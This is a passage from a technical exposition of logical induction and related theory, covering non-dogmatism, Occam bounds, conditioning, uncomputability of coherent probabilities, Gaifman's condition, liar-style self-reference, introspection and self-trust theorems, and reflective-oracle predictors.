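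A programmer could pass the test by writing 30.1% into the program, so the paper asks for the right frequency on every sequence that resembles tosses of a biased coin. Its definition of resemblance is more exact than the later one. In any sample that a fast program picks out, the frequency among the first m sentences must stay within

c × k × √(log log m) / √m

of p, where k is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant. Real coin tosses stay within such a margin with probability 1. The paper's algorithm compares each candidate probability with the frequencies observed so far in samples that short programs pick out, and returns the candidate that best withstands the comparison.

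This algorithm passes the general test. If a sentence is repeatedly double-negated, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to the resulting sentences approach 1 when the original is a theorem and 0 when it is refutable. When the original is independent, it is unclear whether they converge. The paper leaves open whether any method could pass the test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

### Forecasters who gamble

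*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) was a second attempt, and it dealt with slow feedback. It replaced the clusters with fair coins. Forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see the result for a coin only after making all their predictions about it. The usual way to choose among forecasters, comparing their total errors, fails in this setting.

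Suppose an honest forecaster always says 50%, a gambler always says heads, and each prediction loses points equal to the square of its error. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, 1,000 of them about the fourth coin, and the honest forecaster has lost about 278 points. The gambler has lost at most 111 if the fourth coin was heads and at least 1,000 if it was tails, so the lead never stops changing hands. If a second gambler always says tails, no method can bring its average loss down to that of the best forecaster so far, because it would have to favor the correct side of every coin. Giving later predictions less weight would help with these coins, but not with coins that repeat far more often.

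The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known. If one forecaster on its list makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp converges to those predictions. This is not guaranteed for forecasters who are merely good, and the bounds on how long convergence takes are extremely weak. The paper also gives no reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation will add up to about 1, and it offers no satisfactory definition of randomness relative to forecasters with limited time.

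In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented EvOp as the solution to one half of the problem. The other half was inductive coherence, the weaker standard for related sentences, and no method yet achieved both. Logical induction did so within months. The same prices converge, become coherent and follow the frequencies of random-looking sequences, and the unbiasedness theorems hold even if no trader predicts a sequence well. The definition of pseudorandomness by weightings also provides a workable notion of what looks random to a limited reasoner.

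It applies only to sentences that the theory can prove or disprove. *Benford Test with Gaps* describes a harder version of the test that mixes in undecidable sentences, and proves that no algorithm can meet a similar but stronger requirement.

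## Statements that can be neither proved nor refuted

An independent sentence has no proof or refutation, so nobody can check its price by counting how often such sentences turn out to be true. The price can instead be interpreted using *completions* of PA. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains all of PA's axioms and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. PA has infinitely many completions, which differ on the sentences PA leaves undecided. By a theorem usually credited to Gaifman, assigning coherent probabilities to sentences is equivalent to spreading a total weight of 1 over the completions. The probability of a sentence is the weight of the completions that contain it. If an independent sentence has a limit price of 30 cents, the completions that contain it have 30% of the weight.

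Demski's 2012 prior is one way to distribute probability. It starts from some axioms, draws sentences at random, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the resulting set. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, describes a variant that draws random programs instead, each of which may print an endless list of sentences.

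The logical induction criterion does not determine the weights, so two logical inductors may converge to different prices for the same independent sentence. It does rule out some limiting prices, including $0 and $1.

### A dollar spent by halves

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving anything except logical truths and falsehoods a probability of 0 or 1, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from either value. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken. A logical inductor may break the rule on any finite number of days. But unlike a Bayesian, it can recover from extreme prices, and its limit prices obey a version of the rule called *non-dogmatism*:

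- If the theory does not refute A, then P∞(A) > 0.
- If the theory does not prove A, then P∞(A) < 1.

To prove the first part, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who starts with one dollar and spends half of what remains each time the price of A halves.

| Price of A falls below | Shares held | Total spent, at most | Worth if A is true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 50 cents | $0.50 |
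| 1/4 | 2 | 75 cents | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 87.5 cents | $2.12 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 99.9 cents | $9.00 |

The theory does not refute A, so on every day some plausible world makes A true. If the price of A approached zero, the trader would keep buying forever. Its possible worth would grow without limit while its loss never exceeded a dollar, so it would exploit the market. A trader that buys "not A" in the same way keeps the price of A from approaching $1.

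The limit price may still be extremely small. If this trader were number 10 on LIA's list, the proof that nobody exploits LIA would limit its winnings to 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. That would guarantee only that the price of A stays above roughly 2^−6,145 dollars.

### Short sentences and endless lists of axioms

A more precise bound depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The *Occam bounds* state that there is a constant C > 0, the same for all sentences, such that

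P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^−κ(A) if the theory does not refute A, and

P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(A) if the theory does not prove A.

A sentence that a 20-bit program prints therefore keeps a probability of at least about a millionth of C. The constant depends on the market and the programming language, and it may be tiny.

The proof uses a family of traders, one for each whole number k. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence A whose shares cost less than 2^−κ(A)/(k + 1) each. It spends at most 2^−κ(A) dollars on A, and in a language of this kind these amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences. No program can compute κ(A), but the trader can keep searching for shorter ways to print A. Its estimate of 2^−κ(A) then rises towards the true value without exceeding it, so the trader never overspends. If no constant C worked, every trader would at some point hold k + 1 shares of a sentence that the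 theory does not refute, having spent at most $1. A single trader could then copy members of the family at reduced scale, with weight ½ on trader 4, ¼ on trader 16, ⅛ on trader 64 and so on. It would risk at most $1 in total for possible gains of about $2, $4, $8 and so on, and would exploit the market.

If a theory has infinitely many axioms, a reasoner can give each one a positive probability and still give all of them together probability zero. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation of mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a reasoner starts from pure logic, with a symbol for "is a member of" but no axioms about it, and gives each axiom of ZFC a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The probability that the first ten are all true would then be below 0.1%, and the probability that all of them are true would be zero.

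*Uniform non-dogmatism* excludes this. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then there is some ε > 0 such that every sentence in the sequence has a limit price of at least ε. Suppose the nth sentence is "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true". If ZFC is consistent, the limit prices of these sentences are all at least some fixed ε, so the completions that contain all of ZFC have positive total weight. The proof again uses a family of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in total, choosing sentences on the list that cost less than 1/(k + 1) dollars. The shares may be in many different sentences, but these can all be true in one plausible world.

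### Adding axioms by conditioning

A reasoner that starts from pure logic can thus take ZFC or PA seriously as a possibility. It can also adopt either theory, by conditioning on the axioms. As in ordinary probability theory, the conditional price of A given B is

Pₙ(A | B) = Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(B).

Early prices can make this formula give a conditional probability above 1. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 while B costs one cent, the result is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the conditional probability at 1, and also set it to 1 when the price of B is zero.

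The conditional prices given B are a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom (*closure under conditioning*), so everything proved about logical inductors applies to them too. The same is true if one conditions on a growing list of axioms, adding one a day, as long as a program can list them efficiently. For example, conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on the axioms of PA in this way produces a logical inductor for PA.

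The proof turns any trader who exploits the conditional prices into one who exploits the original ones. Suppose "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 40 cents, so the conditional price of A given B is 12/40 of a dollar, or 30 cents. When the first trader buys a share of A for 30 cents, the second buys a share of "A and B" for 12 cents and sells 0.3 shares of B for 12 cents, paying nothing overall. If B is false, the second trader neither gains nor loses. If B is true, it gains 70 cents when A is true and loses 30 cents when A is false, like the first trader. Conditional prices are calculated by dividing by the price of B, or of the growing list of axioms, and uniform non-dogmatism keeps that price from approaching zero.

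If the theory refutes B, the theorem still holds trivially. Once the deductive process has exposed the contradiction, no plausible worlds remain, so no trader's possible winnings can grow further.

### Predicting a sequence of bits

Some sentences are independent because they concern something other than mathematics. Suppose we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for the result of an observation, but add no axioms about them. A string such as 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃", and the limit price of that sentence is a probability that the observations begin 0, 1, 1. Conditioning on the observations made so far gives a prediction of the next one.

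Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for such predictions in 1964. A universal computer, which can run any program, is given random bits as its program, and M(s) is the probability that its output begins with the string s. Any particular 20-bit program has probability 2^−20, so sequences that short programs generate get the most weight. M is called the *universal semimeasure*, with "semi" because some programs stop printing, so M(s0) and M(s1) may add up to less than M(s). Apart from a constant amount of error, M predicts at least as well as any computable method. No program can compute M, but a program can approximate it from below, since running more programs for longer can only increase the total probability found so far.

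The limit prices of a logical inductor *dominate* M, which means that some constant C > 0 satisfies

P∞(s) ≥ C × M(s) for every finite string s.

If C were 1/1,000, for example, P∞ would do worse than M by at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, on the logarithmic score used for Beygelzimer's markets, however long the sequence. The trader behind this result buys strings priced far below M. If it pays less than a hundredth of M for each share, its average payout, weighted by M, is more than a hundred times what it spent. The trader must receive at least that average on some sequence of bits, and every sequence remains plausible because the theory has no axioms about the bits.

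The converse is false. If we number all programs that need no input, we can call a sequence of bits *matching* if its nth bit equals the nth program's output whenever that program stops and prints 0 or 1. The other bits can be either 0 or 1. No program can compute a matching sequence. If one did, we could write another program that looks up its own number, computes the bit with that number and prints the opposite.

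A program can, however, list all the conditions on the bits, by running every program and noting those that stop. The conditions are consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives a positive probability to the matching sequences as a group. M gives them zero. Suppose instead that it gave them 10%:

1. At some finite length, the strings that begin a matching sequence have a combined weight of at most 12%. There are only finitely many of these strings, so a program can store them.
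2. To find the nth bit, the program improves its estimate of M until it has found a weight of 8% on continuations of the stored strings that reach the nth bit. It chooses the value of the bit that has at least half of this weight.
3. If that value were wrong, at least 4% of the 12% would belong to sequences that do not match. That would leave at most 8% for the matching ones, which have 10%. So the program always chooses correctly.

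The program would therefore compute a matching sequence, which is impossible. So P∞(s) is more than a million times M(s) for some string s, and the same holds for any other factor.

One can write a completion of PA as a sequence of bits, one for each sentence, and M gives all these completions together a weight of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that simply conditioning M on more axioms of PA each day would not produce a good reasoner about arithmetic, because the probability of the axioms would approach zero and the conditional probabilities might then become unreliable.

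### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

P∞ does better than M on arithmetic, but no program can compute P∞ or even approximate it from below. Neither is possible for any other coherent probability distribution over PA.

Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for all sentences to any desired precision. It could then go through a list of all the sentences, A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and label each one true or false, always keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. For example, if the choices so far have a joint probability of 4%, the next sentence, A, splits this into two parts, one where A is true and one where it is false. They add up to 4%, so at least one is 2% or more. The program computes both to within half a percentage point and chooses the part with the larger estimate, whose true value must be at least 1%. It never has to determine whether a probability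 is exactly zero, which might take forever.

Every finite set of choices has a positive probability, so PA does not refute it. The choices as a whole are therefore consistent, and they include every theorem because the negation of a theorem has probability zero. So the program has computed a completion of PA. It could then produce a matching sequence by setting the nth bit to 1 if the completion contains "the nth program prints 1" and to 0 otherwise. The bits would match because PA proves what each program that stops will print. No program can compute such a sequence, so no program can compute coherent probabilities over PA.

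Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove this by the same route. They start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of scientific reasoning: a language rich enough for science, and probabilities that we can actually access. They study the probability functions that are coherent over PA and show that some are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to each value. But no program can approach the values of any of them only from below or only from above. An approximation from below would be enough to compute the function, because a lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A.

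One example of a limit-computable function goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the sentences already accepted refute it. It is limit-computable because a program can guess that a sentence is safe to accept and revise the guess if it finds a refutation. The function assigns probability 1 to every sentence in a single completion and 0 to every other sentence, so new evidence can never change its probabilities. Mixing several such completions helps, but a finite mixture still assigns 0 or 1 to some independent sentences. P∞ is also limit-computable, since the daily prices are the estimates, and it never assigns 0 or 1 to an independent sentence.

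No single list of probabilities can be both computable and coherent. In logical induction, each day's prices are computable, but only the limit prices are coherent, and those cannot be computed. No program can compute how many days a given price needs to come within a cent of its limit.

Mercier and colleagues regard limit-computable probabilities as useless to finite beings, who can't tell how far off an estimate is. This seems right as a criticism of P∞ alone. But a logical inductor's reasoning at any time consists of its daily prices, and theorems such as provability induction apply directly to those prices. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing all of it from the start, which is roughly what the daily prices are meant to provide.

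### Laws that hold in every case

Gaifman also required that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of its cases confirmed. Let the law be "every number has property F". It implies each of its cases, so its probability after the cases 0 to n is

P(law) / P(0 to n all have F).

Suppose the law starts at 20%. If the probability that the first n cases all hold levels off at 50% as n grows, then confirming those cases raises confidence in the law to no more than 40%. Confidence approaches 100% if and only if that probability falls to 20%, the law's own starting probability. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove this equivalence in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* for laws whose starting probability is not zero.

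In the example, the remaining 30% belongs to completions that contain the law's negation, "some number lacks F", along with every case of the law: "0 has F", "1 has F", "2 has F" and so on. Each of these completions is still consistent, because no finite part of it contains a contradiction. Logicians interpret them as descriptions of number systems with extra elements beyond all the ordinary whole numbers. Gaifman's condition requires their total probability to be zero.

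A logical inductor has to give some probability to statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. For example, the slow program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only case by case. Any finite number of cases together has a limit price of $1. By non-dogmatism, the limit price of the general law is lower, perhaps 70 cents. Conditioning on more cases divides 70 cents by $1 each time, so confidence in the law stays at 70% forever. The consistency of PA is another law of this kind, if PA is in fact consistent. Hutter and colleagues note the same conflict. Gaifman's condition is incompatible with giving a positive probability to every sentence that is true in some interpretation, so they give up the second requirement.

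Even without non-dogmatism, a computable reasoner could not converge to coherent probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues show that if a coherent probability over PA satisfies the condition for all sentences, it gives 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 to every other. PA settles the sentences that a finite computation can check, and the condition then fixes the correct values for "for every x" sentences, then for "for every x there is a y" sentences, and so on. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. A formula can define anything limit-computable, so no computable market can converge to such probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise state that no method can combine computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition, even when the condition covers only laws with checkable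 cases.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that assumes much less than full coherence. Suppose a computable method has some plausible coherence properties and converges to probability 1 on every true law whose individual cases a program can check. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is such a law. The method must then assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it states that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

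Such a method conflicts with non-dogmatism if its prices converge and, in the limit, respect implication and negation. If the twin prime conjecture is false, then "there are no twin primes above n" is a true law for some n. That law has a limit price of $1, so the conjecture has a limit price of $0. The same holds for every false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y". If every true sentence of this form had a positive limit price, then a sentence of this form would be true exactly when its price eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. This would give a fixed procedure for turning any claim "for every x there is a y" into an equivalent claim "there is an x such that for every y", and logicians have proved that no such procedure exists. So some true sentence of the first form must have a limit price of $0, although PA never refutes it if PA proves only truths.

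The logical inductor's violation of Gaifman's condition is therefore a poor reason to prefer another computable method. A reasoner could price every general law with checkable cases at $1 until it finds a counterexample, and it would eventually be right about all of them. But it would have to break the rules of probability even in the limit, and if it kept the few rules that the argument uses, it would come to reject some true sentences completely. A logical inductor makes a milder mistake, since it learns to expect the next output of prg to be 0, 1 or 2, and only its price for the general law stays too low.

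A price of 70 cents for the law is still a mistake for anyone who wants to know about the ordinary whole numbers rather than what PA leaves open. Further thinking will not raise the price to $1. Someone who is convinced of the law on other grounds can condition on it, which amounts to adding it to PA as an axiom. If a program can list the new theory's axioms and they are all true, there are also laws that the new theory cannot prove.

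## What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor's prices come from a program, and PA can express statements about the output of any program. The reasoner therefore has to price some sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of Goldbach's conjecture on day 100 is above 70 cents". The deductive process eventually settles this sentence, because a record of the program's computation for day 100 can be turned into a proof. But on day 100 the reasoner has to set the price of this sentence at the same time as the price of Goldbach's conjecture.

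### "My price today is below 50 cents"

By a method that Gödel invented, one can write a sentence Lₙ for every day n such that PA proves

Lₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Lₙ) < 0.5.

Lₙ thus amounts to "my price on day n is below 50 cents". It resembles the liar's "this sentence is false", because a low price makes it true and a high price makes it false. Sentences of this kind are the reason for the continuity rule, because a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and otherwise sells one would always profit from them:

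| Price of Lₙ on day n | Lₙ is | The trader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | buys | 60 cents |
| 49.9 cents | true | buys | 50.1 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sells | 50 cents |
| 60 cents | false | sells | 60 cents |

LIA's adjustment rule adds the number of shares ordered to the price. No price is stable against this trader, because the rule would move every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0.

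A permitted trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price changes, so there is a stable price in between at which it orders nothing. If that price is exactly 50 cents, Lₙ is false and a seller would have made 50 cents, but this trader misses that profit because it isn't selling.

The price also cannot stay away from 50 cents. Suppose it is 40 cents or less on infinitely many days. Lₙ is true on each of those days, and the deductive process eventually confirms this. A trader that buys below 45 cents, and limits its unsettled shares as in the earlier proofs, makes at least 55 cents on every share and exploits the market. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader can do the same by selling. The argument works for any distance from 50 cents, and for any other threshold p between 0 and 1. If Lₙ states that its own price on day n is below p, then

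Pₙ(Lₙ) → p as n → ∞.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this resistance to the liar's paradox.

With a threshold of 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents, even though each sentence is either true or false. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could keep paying about 80 cents for shares worth $1. If it were always slightly above, every sentence would be false. By recurring unbiasedness, the fraction of true sentences must keep returning to about 80%, both in the whole sequence and in any sample picked by an efficient rule. Whether a particular sentence is true depends on distant decimal places of its price, which traders can't exploit because their orders are continuous.

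### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

The *introspection* theorem covers sentences about the reasoner's prices in general. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and choose a range from a to b and a margin ε > 0. Then for all large enough n:

- If Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between a + ε and b − ε, the price on day n of "Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a and b" is above 1 − ε.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is below a − ε or above b + ε, the price on day n of that sentence is below ε.

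Suppose that ε is one cent and that Aₙ costs 73 cents on day n. For large n, the reasoner then prices "Aₙ costs between 70 and 75 cents today" above 99 cents, and "Aₙ costs between 75 and 80 cents today" below 1 cent. If Aₙ instead costs 74.9 cents, which is within the one-cent margin around 75, the theorem guarantees nothing about either sentence. The range can change from day to day, and the margin can shrink toward zero but is always positive.

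Traders enforce this because their orders can depend on the current day's prices. Suppose Aₙ costs 73 cents and the sentence "Aₙ costs between 70 and 75 cents today" costs only 60. A trader can buy the second sentence whenever the first price makes it true. The deductive process later confirms the sentence, and the trader gains 40 cents. As with provability induction, this argument only rules out mistakes that recur forever.

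Some margin of error in self-knowledge is unavoidable. Suppose a reasoner always priced correct sentences about its current prices at exactly $1 and incorrect ones at exactly $0. PA proves that Lₙ is equivalent to "Lₙ costs less than 50 cents today", so a reasoner that had learned this would give the two sentences the same price. If that price is below 50 cents, the second sentence is correct and should cost $1. If it is 50 cents or more, the second sentence is incorrect and should cost $0. Both cases are contradictory, so the reasoner would have to give up either exact self-knowledge or the equivalence. A logical inductor achieves both approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero.

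### What a theory cannot prove about its own proofs

A reasoner can know its own beliefs without trusting them. Two theorems limit what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, provided that the theory is consistent, contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that it can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only for sentences A that it can also prove.

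By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if this conjecture is provable in PA, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which the conjecture is a contradiction. The statement then amounts to "PA does not prove a contradiction", so PA cannot prove it unless PA is inconsistent.

A logical inductor does not have to prove a sentence to give it a high price. Let Con(m) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has m or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, then for every computable function f,

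Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1 as n → ∞.

For instance, the reasoner learns by day n to expect no proof of a contradiction within Ack(n,n) symbols. As with programs that never stop, this follows from provability induction, because PA can prove each Con(f(n)) by checking the finitely many strings of at most f(n) symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues' slides also give a bounded version of Gödel's self-referring sentence. For every n, PA proves that G(n) is equivalent to "G(n) has no proof of f(n) or fewer characters". If G(n) had such a proof, PA could verify it and so refute G(n), which is impossible if PA is consistent. So G(n) has no such proof, and PA can prove this by checking every string up to that length. G(n) is therefore a theorem, but every proof of it is longer than f(n) characters. By provability induction, its price on day n still approaches $1.

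A logical inductor can also learn that theories stronger than its own are consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to assign high probability to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, although PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. A program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would do the same, but it would also treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until it found the contradiction. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

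The reasoner still does not become certain that PA is free of contradictions at every proof length. PA does not prove its own consistency, so non-dogmatism keeps the limit price of that sentence below $1. The deductive process never rules out worlds in which a contradiction has a "proof" whose length exceeds every ordinary whole number.

### Expecting one's future prices

These results concern trust in PA. To describe a reasoner's trust in its own future prices, we need its estimate of a number. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that PA can define, such as the fraction of 7s among the first trillion digits of pi. On day n the reasoner's estimate, written Eₙ(X), is the average price of the n sentences

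"X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n".

On day 4, for example, these sentences might cost $1, 90 cents, 60 cents and 10 cents, which gives an estimate of 0.65. The estimates converge, and in the long run the estimate of a sum matches the sum of the estimates, as it should for expected values. If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate of X approaches the sentence's price.

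Now let X be the price that a sentence will have on some later day. A person who obeys the laws of probability never expects new evidence to move a belief in a particular direction. If there is an even chance that tomorrow's evidence will raise my probability for rain to 90% or lower it to 30%, then it should be 60% today. A logical inductor learns to meet the same condition, although its future prices also change because it has had more time to compute. Let f(n) be a day later than n that is reasonably quick to compute, such as 2ⁿ. The theorem of *no expected net update* is that

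Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ("the price of Aₙ on day f(n)") → 0 as n → ∞.

*Expected future expectations* is the corresponding result for estimates. As n grows, the reasoner's estimate of a quantity on day n approaches its estimate, also on day n, of what it will estimate on a later day f(n).

Suppose instead that Aₙ keeps costing 50 cents on day n while the reasoner estimates its later price at 60 cents. A trader can buy a share of Aₙ for 50 cents and sell 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences behind the estimate, for a total of 60 cents. On day f(n), it sells its share of Aₙ at the current price and owes about the same amount on the sentences it sold, so it keeps about 10 cents. If the price is 83 cents, for example, it receives 83 cents and owes about 83. By limiting how many such deals it has open at once, the trader could repeat this forever and exploit the market. It never finds out whether Aₙ is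 true, so the theorem holds for independent sentences too.

### "If I will believe it, it is probably true"

Roughly, the *self-trust* theorem is that if the reasoner conditions today on its price for Aₙ being above p on a later day f(n), it assigns Aₙ a probability of at least p.

The exact version uses a gradual switch s. Its value is 0 if the price on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if the price is at least p + δₙ, and in between it rises evenly. The width δₙ is positive and shrinks to zero. Counting Aₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem states that

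Eₙ(Aₙ × s) ≥ p × Eₙ(s),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

For example, let p be 0.95. Suppose Aₙ costs 30 cents today and the reasoner sees a 20% chance that its price will be above 95 cents on day f(n). If we ignore the width of the switch and the error, the reasoner must assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 20% = 19% to the later price being high and Aₙ being true. So although it gives Aₙ only 30% today, its probability for Aₙ given a high later price is at least 95%. At most 11 of the 30 percentage points remain for the other 80% of cases, so its probability for Aₙ if the later price isn't high is at most about 14%.

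The switch has to be gradual because of sentences like Lₙ. Let Aₙ be the sentence "my price on day f(n) is below 50 cents". Given that this later price is 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability of 0 rather than 50%. A theorem with a sharp threshold would therefore be false. With the gradual switch, Aₙ × s is always 0, so by the theorem Eₙ(s) must approach 0. The reasoner expects its later price to be so close to 50 cents that s is almost 0. It can still trust its later beliefs in general, even though it would correct them in this case.

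However, a reasoner can satisfy the self-trust theorem even if its later prices are wrong, because the theorem only compares its prices with its estimates of its own future prices. Suppose PA is consistent and the price of "PA is consistent" settles at 70 cents. The reasoner comes to expect a later price of about 70 cents, which satisfies the theorem, even though the price of this true sentence never approaches $1.

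The guarantee is also only asymptotic. At any finite time the inequality may hold only up to an additive error, which matters most when a high later price is unlikely. If the reasoner assigns such a price a probability of only 0.1% and the error is also 0.1%, the theorem allows any conditional probability.

Löb's theorem is no obstacle to the reasoner's trust in itself, because the reasoner has not proved "if my later price for A is above 95 cents, then A is true", a claim that is false for many sentences. It has only learned to set its prices so that no efficient trader can profit from a difference between its present and expected future beliefs. Mathematicians can prove that logical inductors learn, but that proof is separate from the reasoner's self-trust.

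### Oracles that toss a coin

Another approach to self-reference uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that no program could replace. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 for programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Such a program can query the oracle about whether a given program with access to the same oracle, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

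*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "liar" machine that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin, which makes the machine's probability exactly one half. A logical inductor's price for Lₙ also approaches one half, but the price is deterministic and doesn't have to equal one half exactly.

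Some programs never stop, but the oracle has to treat them as if they did. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50% and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if the machine's probability of outputting 1 were any fixed number from 30% to 50%. This divides the missing 20% between the two outputs, so every machine gives complete predictions.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses reflective oracles to improve on Solomonoff's predictor M. No program can compute M's forecasts, so M's mixture of hypotheses leaves out sources whose behaviour depends on those forecasts. This can prevent M from learning even a simple rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits depend on M's predictions. M never becomes reliably confident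 of the repetition. A reflective oracle makes possible a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses and gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. Kusum proves that this predictor learns the rule no matter how the odd-numbered bits are produced.

The main theorem covers any computable rule that limits the probability of the next bit to some range, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1 where the rule has nothing to add. If the source respects the rule, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ε is at most

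(K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, for example, the predictor would on average miss by more than 10 percentage points at most about 3,500 times. To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival that copies the predictor's forecasts and moves each one to the nearest point in the permitted range. The rival can consult the oracle about those forecasts, so it belongs to the predictor's own class and can outperform the predictor only by a limited amount.

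Kusum's predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If the forecasts in a given range are weighted continuously and the weights sum to infinity, their weighted average error converges to zero. Kusum points out that a logical inductor's average error generally only has to keep returning to zero, and that convergence requires timely feedback. But the problems differ, because Kusum's predictor sees every bit before forecasting the next, while a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to thousands of sentences before it learns whether the first was true.

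Kusum also constructs a second predictor whose forecasts can be used to compute every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. For example, it stores 60% as a forecast of 53.3%. Any sequence of bits begins with at most one of these strings, so the change lowers the probability of a string by at most a factor of three.

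Meulemans and colleagues want predictors that are part of the world they predict, alongside other predictors like them. A Bayesian predictor converges to the truth if it gives the true hypothesis positive weight. But if the world contains a second predictor of the same kind, the true hypothesis has to describe that predictor, whose forecasts depend on the first one's. Adding the missing hypothesis to one predictor's list changes that predictor's forecasts, which makes the other's list out of date.

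Meulemans and colleagues' solution is the *reflective universal inductor*, a weighted mixture of all machines of a certain kind that can consult an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. They prove that such a mixture exists for a broad class of weights, and that if one of these machines generates the world, the mixture's forecasts of the whole future converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. Unlike a reflective oracle, the mixture does not redistribute the probability of machines that never stop, which keeps it closer to Solomonoff's original. But all predictors in such a world must start from the same weights, and each machine must limit how many questions it will ask the oracle for the next bit before it asks the first one. Agents that use the mixture can therefore plan only approximately, though ever further ahead. Whether the mixture is unique for given weights is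 not known.

Neither kind of predictor is computable. If a program could compute the forecasts, another program could always output the bit that the predictor considered less likely, and the predictor would never learn this computable sequence. Kusum notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as are the limit prices of a logical inductor. But the predictor needs the oracle's actual answers for every forecast, whereas a logical inductor uses its daily prices, which a program can compute.

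The oracle also removes most of the uncertainty that logical induction is about. A machine can find out in one step whether the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7 by querying a reflective oracle about a program that computes the digit and outputs 1 if it is a 7 and 0 otherwise. The reflective universal inductor answers questions only about its own forecasts, but its machines have no limit on computing time before each bit, so they could compute the digit themselves. A logical inductor has to assign a probability to the sentence on day n, long before it can compute the digit.

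## Running time and the missing bounds on learning speed

A day in this theory lasts as long as the program needs to compute that day's prices, so a guarantee about day n implies little about speed unless one also knows how long each day's computation takes. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for either the length of a day or the number of days before the prices are good. They say they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity, not efficiency.

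### What one day of LIA costs

On day n, LIA runs the first n traders on its list, limits their budgets and searches for prices.

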